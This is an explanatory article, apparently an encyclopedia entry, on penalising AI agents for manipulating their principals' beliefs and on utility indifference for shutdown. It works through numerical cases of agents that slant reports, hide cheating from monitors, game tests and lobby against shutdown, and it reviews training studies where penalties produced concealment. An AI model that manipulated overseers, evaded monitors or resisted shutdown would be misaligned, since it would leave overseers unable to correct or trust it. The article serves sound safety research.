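# Penalties for Manipulating a Principal's Beliefs

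## Why would an agent try to change its principal's mind, and what would a penalty do?

A penalty for manipulating a principal's beliefs is a proposed safeguard for artificial agents. The *principal* is the person or group the agent works for, who may instruct it, correct it or shut it down. The designers give the agent a goal and subtract from its score whenever its actions change the principal's beliefs. The idea comes from research on keeping AI systems correctable when their designers have made a mistake in the goal.

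The proposal assumes that an agent has a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and that it picks the action with the highest *expected utility*. An action's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given the action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry, which gives an expected utility of 4, so the walker carries it. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If carrying the umbrella were worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking unencumbered 8, the walker would rank the outcomes the same way but leave the umbrella at home, because doing so would have an expected utility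 of 4.4. The scale is arbitrary, though, because multiplying every utility by a hundred changes no decision.

Beliefs also have to be expressed as numbers. A person's *credence* in a claim is how probable they think it is, so someone who is 80% confident has a credence of 0.8, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. Credences should change with evidence. Under the usual rule, a person who learns something drops the possibilities it rules out and scales up their credences in the rest so that they sum to 1 again. Learning consists of such changes, so a change in credence doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong, which is a problem for the penalty.

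### Why a false belief can pay

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report that they are broken, and it remains correctable even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

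Most utility functions give an agent reasons to manipulate its programmers' beliefs. Suppose the programmers meant the agent to maximise a function U\* but gave it U by mistake. If the agent works this out, it also works out that the programmers would change U to U\* if they knew, and that a future in which it pursues U\* contains less U. Judged by U, the agent does better if the programmers keep believing that U and U\* are the same. It has this incentive even if it has no malice and no attachment to its own existence.

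The size of the motive is easy to write down. Let p be the probability that the principal allows the agent to carry on, and let V(go) and V(stop) be the agent's expected utility in the two cases. Its expected utility overall is

p · V(go) + (1 − p) · V(stop),

so a message that raises p by some amount δ is worth δ · (V(go) − V(stop)) to the agent. Whether the message is true appears nowhere in that expression. If the facts would persuade the principal to carry on, the agent can simply report the facts. If the facts would persuade the principal to stop, the agent gains from the principal's error or ignorance. The motive can also run backwards. When V(stop) is the larger number, the agent gains by alarming its principal into shutting it down, and Soares and colleagues prove that a badly chosen reward for shutdown has this effect in their model.

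An agent may also have reason to influence decisions other than shutdown. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes two that matter for systems that work through language. An agent might talk a human evaluator into giving it better feedback than it has earned, or talk a human gatekeeper into giving it more freedom to act. More generally, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that an AI system's reward usually depends in some way on what people do, so a system that can influence people with little effort will often have an incentive to do it, and a longer planning horizon gives it more chances.

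A recent experiment shows how strong this pressure can be. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) built a courtroom game from the records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. One language model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. Another played a juror, who reported a probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor for raising that probability, with a small bonus for correct formatting, and did not tell it to lie. When the juror's starting probability was 0.1, a hundred steps of training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of two models and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Claims of invented evidence rose from about one per game to more than six. The experiment shows that training can make a model less honest when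 its score depends almost entirely on someone else's credence. It does not show a model protecting itself from correction, because the juror had no power over the prosecutor.

### The penalty term

The obvious repair is to make the shift itself expensive. The general form is familiar from work on side effects, where the worry is an agent that breaks a vase because the vase stood on the shortest path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent its task reward minus a weight times the deviation of the world from some baseline state. Put the principal's beliefs in place of the world and the formula becomes

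score = U − λ · D(b, b₀).

U is the utility the agent gets from its task. The principal's credences after the agent acts are b, and the credences chosen for comparison are b₀. The *belief shift* D is the distance between b and b₀, and the *penalty weight* λ is how much utility the agent loses per unit of shift.

The penalty is still mostly unspecified. Its designer must decide whose beliefs count, since an engineer may supervise the agent from day to day while a board decides whether its project continues. The designer must also decide which beliefs count. If D covers only the claim that the project is safe, the agent can leave that credence alone and persuade the board that cancellation would be ruinously expensive. The comparison credences b₀ could be those the principal held beforehand or those the principal would have held had the agent done nothing, and the choice changes what the agent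 has reason to do. Finally, the designer must define D and find a way to measure the principal's beliefs.

The remaining choice is λ, the weight on the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an omelette to explain why a weighted penalty is more attractive than a flat prohibition. An agent forbidden to make any irreversible change could never break an egg, whatever the reward for cooking. With a well-chosen weight, an agent would break eggs for the large reward of making an omelette, but wouldn't break a vase to save a little time. The weight separates intended effects from unintended ones by how much the agent gains from them. This works badly for beliefs, because an agent manipulates its principal when it has a lot to gain, which is just when a fixed weight is most likely to be too small.

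### A project report in numbers

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 if the principal lets its project continue and 0 otherwise. The principal lets it continue with a probability equal to the principal's credence that the project is safe. The agent can say nothing, which leaves the credence at 0.5. It can honestly report what it knows, which is mildly bad news and lowers the credence to 0.4. Or it can send a slanted report, which raises the credence to 0.8. Silence is the baseline, and the belief shift is the difference between the credence after a report and the credence after silence.

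| Action | Credence | Belief shift | Score | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 15 | λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Honest report | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 − 0.1λ | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Slanted report | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8 − 0.3λ | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

With no penalty, the agent slants its report. The slanted report scores 8 − 0.3λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty, and silence scores 5, so the two are equal at λ = 10. Above that weight, the agent stays silent. It doesn't give the honest warning at any weight, because the warning scores 1 point less than silence at λ = 0 and the penalty widens the gap, to 2 points at λ = 10.

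The threshold of 10 applies beyond these three options. Any action that raises the credence by x scores 5 + (10 − λ)x, and any action that lowers it by x scores 5 − (10 + λ)x. The agent should therefore raise the credence as far as it can when λ is below 10 and leave it alone when λ is above 10, so no value of λ makes it persuade in moderation. The threshold equals the stake, so if the project were worth 1,000, a weight of 10 would barely reduce the incentive to persuade. Because the scale of utility is arbitrary, a value of λ can be interpreted only relative to the rest of the utility function.

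The penalty can suppress favourable truths as well as warnings. Suppose the project is safer than the principal thinks, and an honest report would raise the credence to 0.7. That report scores 7 − 0.2λ, which falls below the 5 for silence once λ passes 10. The principal could require a report, but in the original example the honest report then outscores the slanted one only when λ exceeds 20. Between 10 and 20, the agent goes back to slanting.

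The example assumes a rather gullible principal. A principal who knew that the agent always sends the slanted report would learn nothing from it and stay at 0.5. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) states the general constraint that if a rational listener knows how the speaker chooses what to reveal, the listener's expected credence afterwards must equal the credence before. Since the principal in the example continues the project with a probability equal to its credence, the agent would have nothing to gain from slanting its reports to a rational principal who knew how it chooses them.

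Most decisions are less smooth than that, and then a persuader can sway even a rational listener. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty faces a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor must report the result of the investigation truthfully but may choose how to investigate. After a complete investigation, the judge would convict only the guilty 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. A result pointing to guilt raises the judge's probability to exactly 0.5, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing how and why the prosecutor chose the test.

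Penalizing this prosecutor for the average belief shift has a perverse effect, because the penalty is largest for the investigation that informs the judge most. The complete investigation leaves the judge certain of guilt or innocence, an average shift of 0.42, while the slanted one shifts the judge's belief by only 0.24 on average. If a conviction counts as 1 and the penalty has weight λ, the complete investigation scores 0.3 − 0.42λ and the slanted one 0.6 − 0.24λ. The complete investigation therefore scores lower at every weight, and above λ = 2.5 the prosecutor prefers not to investigate at all. In the project report example, the penalty was at least larger for the slanted report than for the honest one.

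### Penalising acts and penalising effects

The penalty discussed so far applies to an *effect*, the shift in credence. A designer could instead penalise specific *acts*, such as lying or concealing. Ordinary language makes the same distinction, since a person can lie without being believed but deceives someone only if a false belief results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) accordingly treats "deceive", but not "lie", as a success verb.

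In theory, penalties on acts can make the honest warning the agent's best choice, which the penalty on belief shift could not do. Suppose the agent in the project example is penalized for lying and for withholding what it knows. The slanted report now scores 8 minus the penalty for lying, silence scores 5 minus the penalty for withholding, and the honest warning still scores 4. The warning scores highest if the penalty for lying is above 4 and the penalty for withholding is above 1.

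The difficulty then is defining what to penalise. Suppose Mary is asked whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that he has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Her answer is not a lie on the traditional definition, so a fine for lying would not apply. Soares and colleagues rejected penalties for deception and manipulation largely on this ground, since an agent that still gains from false beliefs has reason to look for ways of producing them that the definition misses. A fine for lying can also miss false statements, because a statement is a lie only if the speaker thinks it is false. Wei and colleagues found that their prosecutors became worse at recognising their own fabrications as training went on, so a fine for lying, strictly defined, would have missed some of them.

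Wei and colleagues avoided that gap by penalizing conduct regardless of what the model believed. They listed eleven strategies, including false information, misrepresentation, threats and impersonating an authority, and used another language model to check each game for them. The prosecutor lost 0.3 for each strategy that appeared. Against a juror who starts at 0.1, the largest possible gain is 0.9, so using three strategies cancelled out even a perfect result. The penalty cut the average number of strategies per game by 55 to 57%. It worked better on coercion than on distortion, which is worrying because distortion is what leaves a principal with false beliefs.

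When the listeners are people, too, how manipulatively an agent acts can differ from how much it changes beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 participants discuss everyday questions with a chatbot, which in some conditions had a hidden aim. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then ran the conversations through several existing tests for manipulative or unethical language. All but one of the resulting scores were essentially uncorrelated with how far participants' ratings had moved, with coefficients between −0.05 and 0.04. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a coefficient of only 0.14. Some of this may be due to the tests, which a single language model applied. Still, the result gives little support for substituting a penalty on manipulative acts for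 a penalty on changes in belief, or the reverse. Because acts and effects can differ, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures a model's propensity to behave manipulatively separately from its efficacy in changing what participants believe or do.

An effects penalty does not require a list of tricks, but it penalizes arguments along with them. In the courtroom game, misrepresentation, fabrication and plain logical appeals all accompanied some of the largest shifts in the juror's credence, so a penalty on those shifts would have applied to all three.

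### Beliefs and values

A principal's decision depends on its preferences as well as its beliefs. Suppose the agent leaves the principal's credence in safety at 0.5 but persuades the principal to care less about risk, so that the project continues with probability 0.8. The agent's task utility is 8, and because the belief shift is zero, the score is also 8 at every value of λ. A penalty on belief shifts alone therefore does not discourage the agent from changing the principal's preferences. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* lists preferences and psychological states, along with beliefs and behaviour, among the things a system may have an incentive to alter.

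It is easy to propose extending the penalty to values, but harder to separate values from beliefs in practice. For example, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate the statement that overworking can improve life outcomes. Someone whose rating rises may have learned something about careers, or may have come to value money more relative to other life outcomes, and the slider moves the same way in either case.

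Values also lack the outside check that beliefs have. If a principal assigns a probability of 0.8 to a dangerous project being safe, later events may show the mistake. Events can't show in the same way that a new tolerance for risk is mistaken, because the principal will judge them by that tolerance. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) treats this kind of change as an agent overriding a person's reward function, with examples ranging from manipulative advertising, propaganda and drugs to coercive brain surgery. In each case, the person's later behavior reflects what the agent did, so a penalty on changed values needs some record of what the principal wanted that the agent hasn't already influenced.

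## Does a penalty remove the motive to manipulate, or only redirect it?

A penalty on acts, beliefs or values doesn't change the agent's original goal. A message that raises the chance of continuing by δ is still worth δ · (V(go) − V(stop)) to the agent before the penalty is subtracted. The difference between V(go) and V(stop) gives the agent a reason to influence the principal's decision, and the penalty doesn't change that difference. Soares and colleagues based their case against penalties on this point.

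### The 2015 argument

Soares and colleagues rejected a design in which the agent maximises U minus explicit penalties for deceiving or manipulating its programmers, for blocking access to its shutdown button, and for building new agents that lack one. Such an agent still gains if its programmers go on mistaking U for the U\* they intended, because each penalty applies only to particular ways of keeping them in error. Because lying now lowers its score, an agent that would otherwise have lied has reason to look for what Soares and colleagues call "exotic ways" of affecting beliefs, which fall outside its utility function's definition of deception.

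A penalty of fixed size also fails if the stakes are high enough. Soares and colleagues prove this in a simple model where the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent can give up some utility to make them less likely to press it. However large the loss, the agent will accept it if shutdown is worth little enough compared with carrying on. The loss can include a penalty, and they point out that such an agent could resist shutdown even if its ordinary utility function penalised resistance.

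Soares and colleagues think that penalizing manipulation is the wrong design, even if a careful definition and a heavy penalty left the agent no way around the definition. In their view, an agent with a reason to look for a way around it has interests opposed to its programmers', and any code that runs such a search is dangerous, even if nobody expects the search to succeed. They compare this design to a toaster that burns the bread, which nobody would fix by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

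This is an engineering judgement that the paper doesn't prove. Many institutions restrain people who would gain by cheating, without trying to remove the motive. Companies audit their accountants, for example. But an auditor knows most of the ways to falsify accounts, so the company can roughly estimate how often fraud would succeed. The designers of a penalty would have to estimate how likely an agent is to miss a way around it, when the agent may be cleverer than they are and may consider options they haven't thought of. The argument is therefore strongest for very capable agents, which are the ones Soares and colleagues had in mind, and weaker for an agent whose overseers understand its options better than it does.

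"Corrigibility" concludes that penalties seem "generally unsatisfactory" and unlikely to lead to a general understanding of corrigibility, so it recommends that early research go into removing the incentive to manipulate altogether. The main method it examines, utility indifference, adjusts the agent's utilities so that the agent expects the same value whichever decision the principal takes. This method doesn't meet all of the paper's requirements either. The argument is a reason to prefer research on removing the incentive, but it doesn't show that a working alternative to penalties exists.

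### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a name to the idea that a penalty moves the agent on to the next-best trick. It describes an agent for which some act X scores highest, and whose designers add a penalty that they think covers every form of X. The agent may then prefer X′, the act most like X that doesn't trigger the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that X′ may be just as dangerous, and that the banned behaviour probably scored highly to begin with. Similar acts tend to reach the same result in much the same way, so they will often score nearly as well.

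The project report from the previous section, where the agent receives 10 if its project continues, shows how this works if we add a fourth act. In this act, the agent reports only true facts and leaves out the bad news, which raises the credence to 0.7. The table compares a fine of 4 for false statements with a penalty on belief shift.

| Action | Credence | No penalty | Fine of 4 for falsehood | Belief-shift penalty, λ = 5 | Belief-shift penalty, λ = 15 |
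|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Honest report | 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Selected true facts | 0.7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Slanted report | 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Any fine above 1 makes the agent switch from the slanted report to the selected facts, which score 7 no matter how large the fine is. The principal ends up nearly as misled as before, even though the agent hasn't said anything false.

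The designers could also fine the agent for withholding what it knows. A fine above 1 was enough when silence was the only way to withhold, but the selected facts score 3 points more than the honest report, so the fine now has to exceed 3. The designers must also define which omissions count, since no report contains everything its writer knows. If the rule is that bad news must appear somewhere in the report, the agent can put it in an appendix. If the principal doesn't read appendices, the credence rises to 0.7 again and the agent avoids the fine. The designers can fix this too, but they may need another fix whenever the agent gains new options or gets better at predicting what its principal will read.

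A penalty on belief shift does better here because it depends on the result, so the agent has no definition of deception to get around. Once λ exceeds 10, the selected facts score less than silence, and so would the report with the appendix. But the agent loses points only for the measured shift. Suppose the designers use a questionnaire, and the agent can get the principal to understate the change, so that a real shift of 0.3 shows up as 0.1. At λ = 15, the slanted report then scores 6.5 instead of 3.5, and the agent sends it.

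Raising λ penalises persuasion more heavily, but it also increases what the agent gains by distorting the measurement. Hiding 0.2 of the shift reduces the agent's penalty by 0.2λ, which is 3 points at λ = 15 and 5 points at λ = 25. In this example, the designers could still deter the slanted report by setting λ above 30, provided that the agent can't hide any more of the shift.

### When the penalty is part of training

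So far the agent has known its utility function, including the penalty, and planned accordingly. Developers of language models usually apply a penalty through reinforcement learning instead. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The penalty lowers some of the scores, but the model need not know that the penalty exists.

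This matters for the 2015 argument because training may change what the model aims at. If the penalty produces a model that doesn't try to keep its principal misinformed, the model has no reason to look for loopholes. Assuming a fixed utility function rules out that outcome. But developers don't usually score a model once it is in use, so the only restraint left is whatever it learned.

Training is also a search that moves a model towards whatever scores well, and behaviour that the penalty misses can score very well. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, compares this process to natural selection among tumour cells, where an immune system that destroys the cells it recognises can leave the others to multiply. The comparison understates the problem because genetic mutation is undirected, whereas gradient-based training nudges a model towards higher expected reward, so it can create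 undetected behaviour as well as favour what is already there. The dangerous search that worried Soares and colleagues can therefore happen in training even if the model itself plans nothing.

### When does a penalty select for concealment?

In Hochberg's mathematical model, an agent learns by reinforcement to do tasks, some of which have no legitimate solution. It can work honestly, cheat overtly, cheat and try to conceal it, or report that the task is unsolvable. Success earns a reward of 1. Honest work on a solvable task subtracts e from the agent's return, cheating subtracts k, and concealing the cheating subtracts a further c. A monitor detects overt cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with the lower probability d_K. The penalty for detected cheating is losing the reward.

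The table gives the payoffs and illustrates their size with the invented values e = 0.2, k = 0.05, c = 0.05, d_O = 0.9 and d_K = 0.2.

| Action | Before the penalty | With the penalty | Example before | Example after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 1 − e | 1 − e | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Giving up on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overt cheating | 1 − k | 1 − d_O − k | 0.95 | 0.05 |
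| Concealed cheating | 1 − c − k | 1 − d_K − c − k | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Before the penalty, overt cheating pays best on every task. With the penalty, concealed cheating pays more than overt cheating whenever

d_O − d_K > c,

that is, whenever concealment reduces the chance of detection by more than it costs. That doesn't yet mean that the agent will cheat. On solvable tasks in the example, honest work pays 0.8 and concealed cheating 0.7, so the penalty restores honest work. On unsolvable tasks honest work earns nothing, and concealed cheating wins unless

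d_K > 1 − c − k.

In the example, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating, but it catches 20%. An agent that isn't sure whether it can solve a task falls between these cases. In this example, it works honestly if it thinks there is less than a 12.5% chance that the task is unsolvable, and otherwise it cheats covertly.

A developer who looks only at the monitor would greatly overestimate how much this penalty reduces cheating. Suppose that 30% of tasks are unsolvable and that the agent knows which they are. Before the penalty, the agent cheats on every task and the monitor flags 90% of tasks. Afterwards, the agent cheats on 30% of tasks and the monitor flags 6%.

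The change may also take a while to appear, so a penalty can look successful for some time and then fail. In Hochberg's model, a behaviour spreads at a rate that depends on how far its payoff exceeds the average, so concealed cheating that starts out rare needs time to overtake overt cheating. The delay grows only with the logarithm of that initial rarity, so it doubles if concealed cheating starts out 10,000 times rarer than overt cheating instead of 100 times rarer.

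If the developer adds a fine on top of the lost reward, concealment gains a bigger advantage over overt cheating because it also avoids the fine. A large enough fine can still deter both, but only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest behaviour. In the invented example, with a monitor that never flags honest behaviour, the fine must exceed 3.5 times the reward. In Hochberg's own example, it must exceed 8.7 times the reward. The developer can't calculate the minimum fine from the monitor's reports, since it depends on how much cheating the monitor misses.

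### Alternatives to a heavier penalty

Hochberg prefers to remove the reward for cheating, for instance by fixing the test that the agent exploited. If no form of cheating is rewarded, concealing it takes effort and gains the agent nothing. But developers fix the flaws that their monitors detect, so these fixes may also favour cheating that the monitors miss.

A developer can also reward the agent for reporting that a task is unsolvable. If a correct report earns 0.9 in the example, reporting beats concealed cheating on tasks that the agent knows it can't solve. But an unchecked report also beats honest work, which earns 0.8, so the developer has to check a sample of reports and give no reward for false ones. Checking about one report in four is best with these numbers. With fewer checks, the agent reports more tasks that it might have solved, and with more checks, it continues concealed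 cheating on tasks it is unsure it can solve. As with the fine, the best share to check depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

The timing of the reward for reports also matters. Hochberg simulated a single neural network that learned from all the tasks together, and introduced the reward at the same time as the penalty. By the end of training, reports had not replaced concealed cheating in about half the runs with one standard training method and in all the runs with another. The network probably learned from the solvable tasks that reporting wasn't worthwhile, and generalized this to the other tasks. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this in nearly all runs.

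Hochberg proposes checking whether a penalty has worked by using a second monitor that plays no part in training. In the example, a second monitor that catches 60% of concealed cheating would flag 18% of tasks, while the training monitor flags 6%. If the penalty had removed the cheating, both would flag none. The comparison fails if whatever evades one monitor also evades the other, so the two need to rely on different evidence. Monitors with different weaknesses can also be useful within the penalty, since cheating is then rewarded only if it escapes all of them.

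### Evidence from trained models

The payoffs follow exactly from Hochberg's assumptions, but nobody has measured the corresponding costs and detection rates in a language model. Hochberg compares the payoff model with nine published experiments on systems trained or selected against detected misbehaviour. In three, the misbehaviour only became harder to detect. In the other six, the outcome depended on factors such as the length of training and the quality of the detector. One of these six used a lie detector to penalise language models for dishonest responses. The models learned to evade a less accurate detector and deceived in more than 85% of their responses, but they became honest when the detector was more accurate.

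Other results are more favourable to penalties. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models earned a reward for passing one visible test. Every run also included a penalty based on a probe, a small classifier that detects signs of deception in a model's internal activity. A large gap between a model's pass rates on the visible test and on all the tests suggests that it is gaming the visible one. The gap exceeded 30 percentage points in only 13 of the 90 runs with the strongest penalty, compared with 21 of 29 additional runs without a penalty. The probe's scores were a poor guide to which models had improved. Of the 119 runs that ended with a low deception score, 75 still had a gap of more than 10 points.

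*HACKTRACE* (2026) also found that strong penalties suppressed shortcuts in coding while weak ones did not. Its longer training runs compared penalties based on two detectors trained on the same labelled examples. By the end, none of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats with the first detector, compared with 50.9% with the second. At a different penalty setting, the first detector did worse than the second.

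Some of the penalties in these experiments made models more honest, which is evidence against the general claim that penalties in training only redirect misbehaviour. But a developer who sees few detections can't tell from that alone whether the penalty has worked, and the two *HACKTRACE* results show how much the outcome can depend on the detector.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes another case, in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The penalty was meant to discourage the shortcuts, but a model could also reduce it by not mentioning them.

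Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of its cheats that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The quoted passage includes no such comparison for the 26% rise in signs of cheating, so the penalty may not have caused it.

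If the number of cheats rose in proportion to the suspicious features, unmentioned cheats roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. At the end of training, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its cheats. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so these percentages may not apply to other runs.

Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI has a similar policy for its misalignment monitors, according to Hochberg. When a monitor flags a sample during training, OpenAI leaves the sample's reward unchanged so that the model doesn't learn to evade the monitors. Both companies give up a chance to correct the model to keep a source of information about it.

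### From cheating to persuasion

Hochberg's model and Google's training run both concern cheating on tasks, so they bear on belief penalties only by analogy. The measure of the principal's beliefs corresponds to the monitor, and persuasion that the measure misses corresponds to concealed cheating. A solvable task is like a case where the truth would persuade the principal to do what the agent wants, and an unsolvable task is like one where the truth would persuade the principal to stop the agent. A penalty would then be most likely to produce honesty when the facts favour the agent and undetected manipulation when they don't, which is when the principal most needs honest reports.

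Removing the reward for cheating also corresponds to ensuring that the agent gains nothing from its principal's mistakes, which is the purpose of utility indifference. Rewarding reports of unsolvable tasks corresponds to rewarding warnings. In the project example, with a fine of 4 for false statements, the honest warning scores 4 and the selected facts score 7, so a bonus of more than 3 would make the warning the agent's best choice. The same bonus could also reward a false alarm about a safe project, so somebody would have to check the warnings. If an honest favourable report scores 7, a selection of true but alarming facts that lowers the credence to 0.4 scores more than 7 with the bonus.

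The analogy fails because the monitor in Hochberg's basic model never flags honest work, whereas a measure of belief shift also registers honest reports. A fine deters concealed cheating only if the monitor flags such cheating more often than honest work. The slanted project report does shift the credence more than the honest one. But in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the complete investigation shifts the judge's belief more than the slanted one, so a heavier penalty makes honesty even less rewarding relative to slanting.

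## Can an agent be made indifferent to what its principal decides?

*Utility indifference* is meant to remove the motive for manipulation by giving the agent the same expected utility whether it carries on, V(go), or is stopped, V(stop). The agent then gains nothing from a message that changes the principal's decision, whether the message is true or false. This approach doesn't require defining deception or measuring beliefs.

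### The detonator

The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes an AI whose motives its makers don't fully understand and a guard who can destroy it with explosives. The guard adds little safety, because an AI that meant to defect would first take control of the explosives or the guard. If the AI valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, it would have no reason to do this, and a plan that ignored the guard would be simpler and so less likely to fail.

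Armstrong's method adds a constant to some of the AI's utilities. Take an event X that either happens or doesn't, such as a quantum measurement that sets off the explosives. For each history of the world up to that point, let U(E₁) be the expected utility if X happens and U(E₀) the expected utility if it doesn't. In every world where X happens, the designers replace the utility u with

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

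If u averages 0 across the worlds with an explosion and 100 across the others, the designers add 100 to the value of each world with an explosion. The AI still ranks those worlds in the same order, but it no longer cares how probable the explosion is. The main attraction is that the designers can do this without understanding u. If they understood u well enough to find the part that rewards defection, they could just remove it.

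Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement partly because its probability stays fixed. The calculation can also break down if the AI becomes certain that X will happen, since it may then require dividing zero by zero. A principal's decision is much less convenient because the agent can change its probability and make it depend on other things. This causes much of the trouble in later versions.

### A model with a shutdown button

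Soares and colleagues put such a decision into a model with three time steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. Its programmers then either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function U that meets five requirements:

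1. If the programmers press the button, U gives the agent reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to cause a press.
4. U gives the agent reason to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Honesty is not a separate requirement on the list, so deceiving the programmers counts against a design only if it is a way to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. Some later work requires even less. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, treats a ban on manipulating or deceiving programmers as outside the paper's scope. Thorstad does require that an agent whose actions would lead to existential catastrophe not try to prevent shutdown requests, which rules out some deception. But Thorstad drops the ban on causing such requests, because an agent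 in that position perhaps ought to encourage them.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent has reason to prevent a press if c is too low and to cause one if c is too high. Their proof compares a default action with a manipulative one that requires the agent to give up some utility. For example, suppose the default leads to a press half the time and yields a utility of 10 if nobody presses. By giving up 1 unit of utility, the agent can falsely reassure the programmers, so that they press only 20% of the time, or falsely alarm them, so that they press 80% of the time.

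| First action | Chance of a press | Value without a press | Expected utility | c = 5 | c = 9 | c = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 10 | 5 + 0.5c | 7.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| False reassurance | 0.2 | 9 | 7.2 + 0.2c | 8.2 | 9 | 9.8 |
| False alarm | 0.8 | 9 | 1.8 + 0.8c | 5.8 | 9 | 12.2 |

The agent reassures its programmers when c is below about 7.3 and alarms them when c is above about 10.7. Between those values, the cost of manipulation exceeds the gain. As that cost falls towards zero, both thresholds approach 10, the value of continuing, so the programmers have to set c almost exactly right. They can hardly do that in advance, because an agent that starts out indifferent will have more to lose from shutdown if it then wins the lottery.

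*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows the same effect in a simulated car factory run by an agent. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button, and loses 2 for each one afterwards. Electric cars earn 1 throughout, but Holtman also varied their reward after the press in steps of 0.5. People press the button after six time steps if the agent doesn't lobby them, but it can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. The agent lobbied for a later press when the reward was 1.5 and for an earlier one when it was 2.5. It stopped lobbying only when the reward was 2.

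### The correcting term

Soares and colleagues therefore adapt Armstrong's method so that the agent calculates the balance itself. Its utility is U_N if no press comes and U_S + f(a₁) if one does. The term f(a₁) has to make the two cases equally good in expectation for every first action:

E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_S + f(a₁) | press; a₁].

Once the agent has chosen a₁, f(a₁) is a constant, so it comes out of the expectation:

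f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

f adds the same amount to the score of every second action, so it can't change which of them is best. After a press, the agent does whatever U_S ranks highest, as the first requirement demands. This avoids circularity, even though what the agent can expect after a press depends on what it will do then, which depends on U, which contains f.

The first half of f is a bonus that gives the agent what it could have expected without a button press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second half is a penalty that takes away what the agent expects to gain from shutdown, which removes its reason to cause a press. This penalty has little in common with a penalty on belief shift, because it offsets the value of an outcome and does not include the programmers' credences.

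With f included, the agent's expected utility after a press is E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁), which equals E[U_N | no press; a₁]. That is also its expected utility without a press, so the chance of a press drops out:

E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

In the example above, the default now scores 10 and both manipulations score 9, whatever the value of c. The agent won't give up any points just to change the chance of a press. If it could manipulate without losing points, however, all three actions would score 10 and it would have no reason to prefer the default.

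### Planning as if no press will come

Under this formula, the agent judges every first action by what would follow if nobody pressed the button. It therefore plans as if a press were impossible, which is a flaw in the design.

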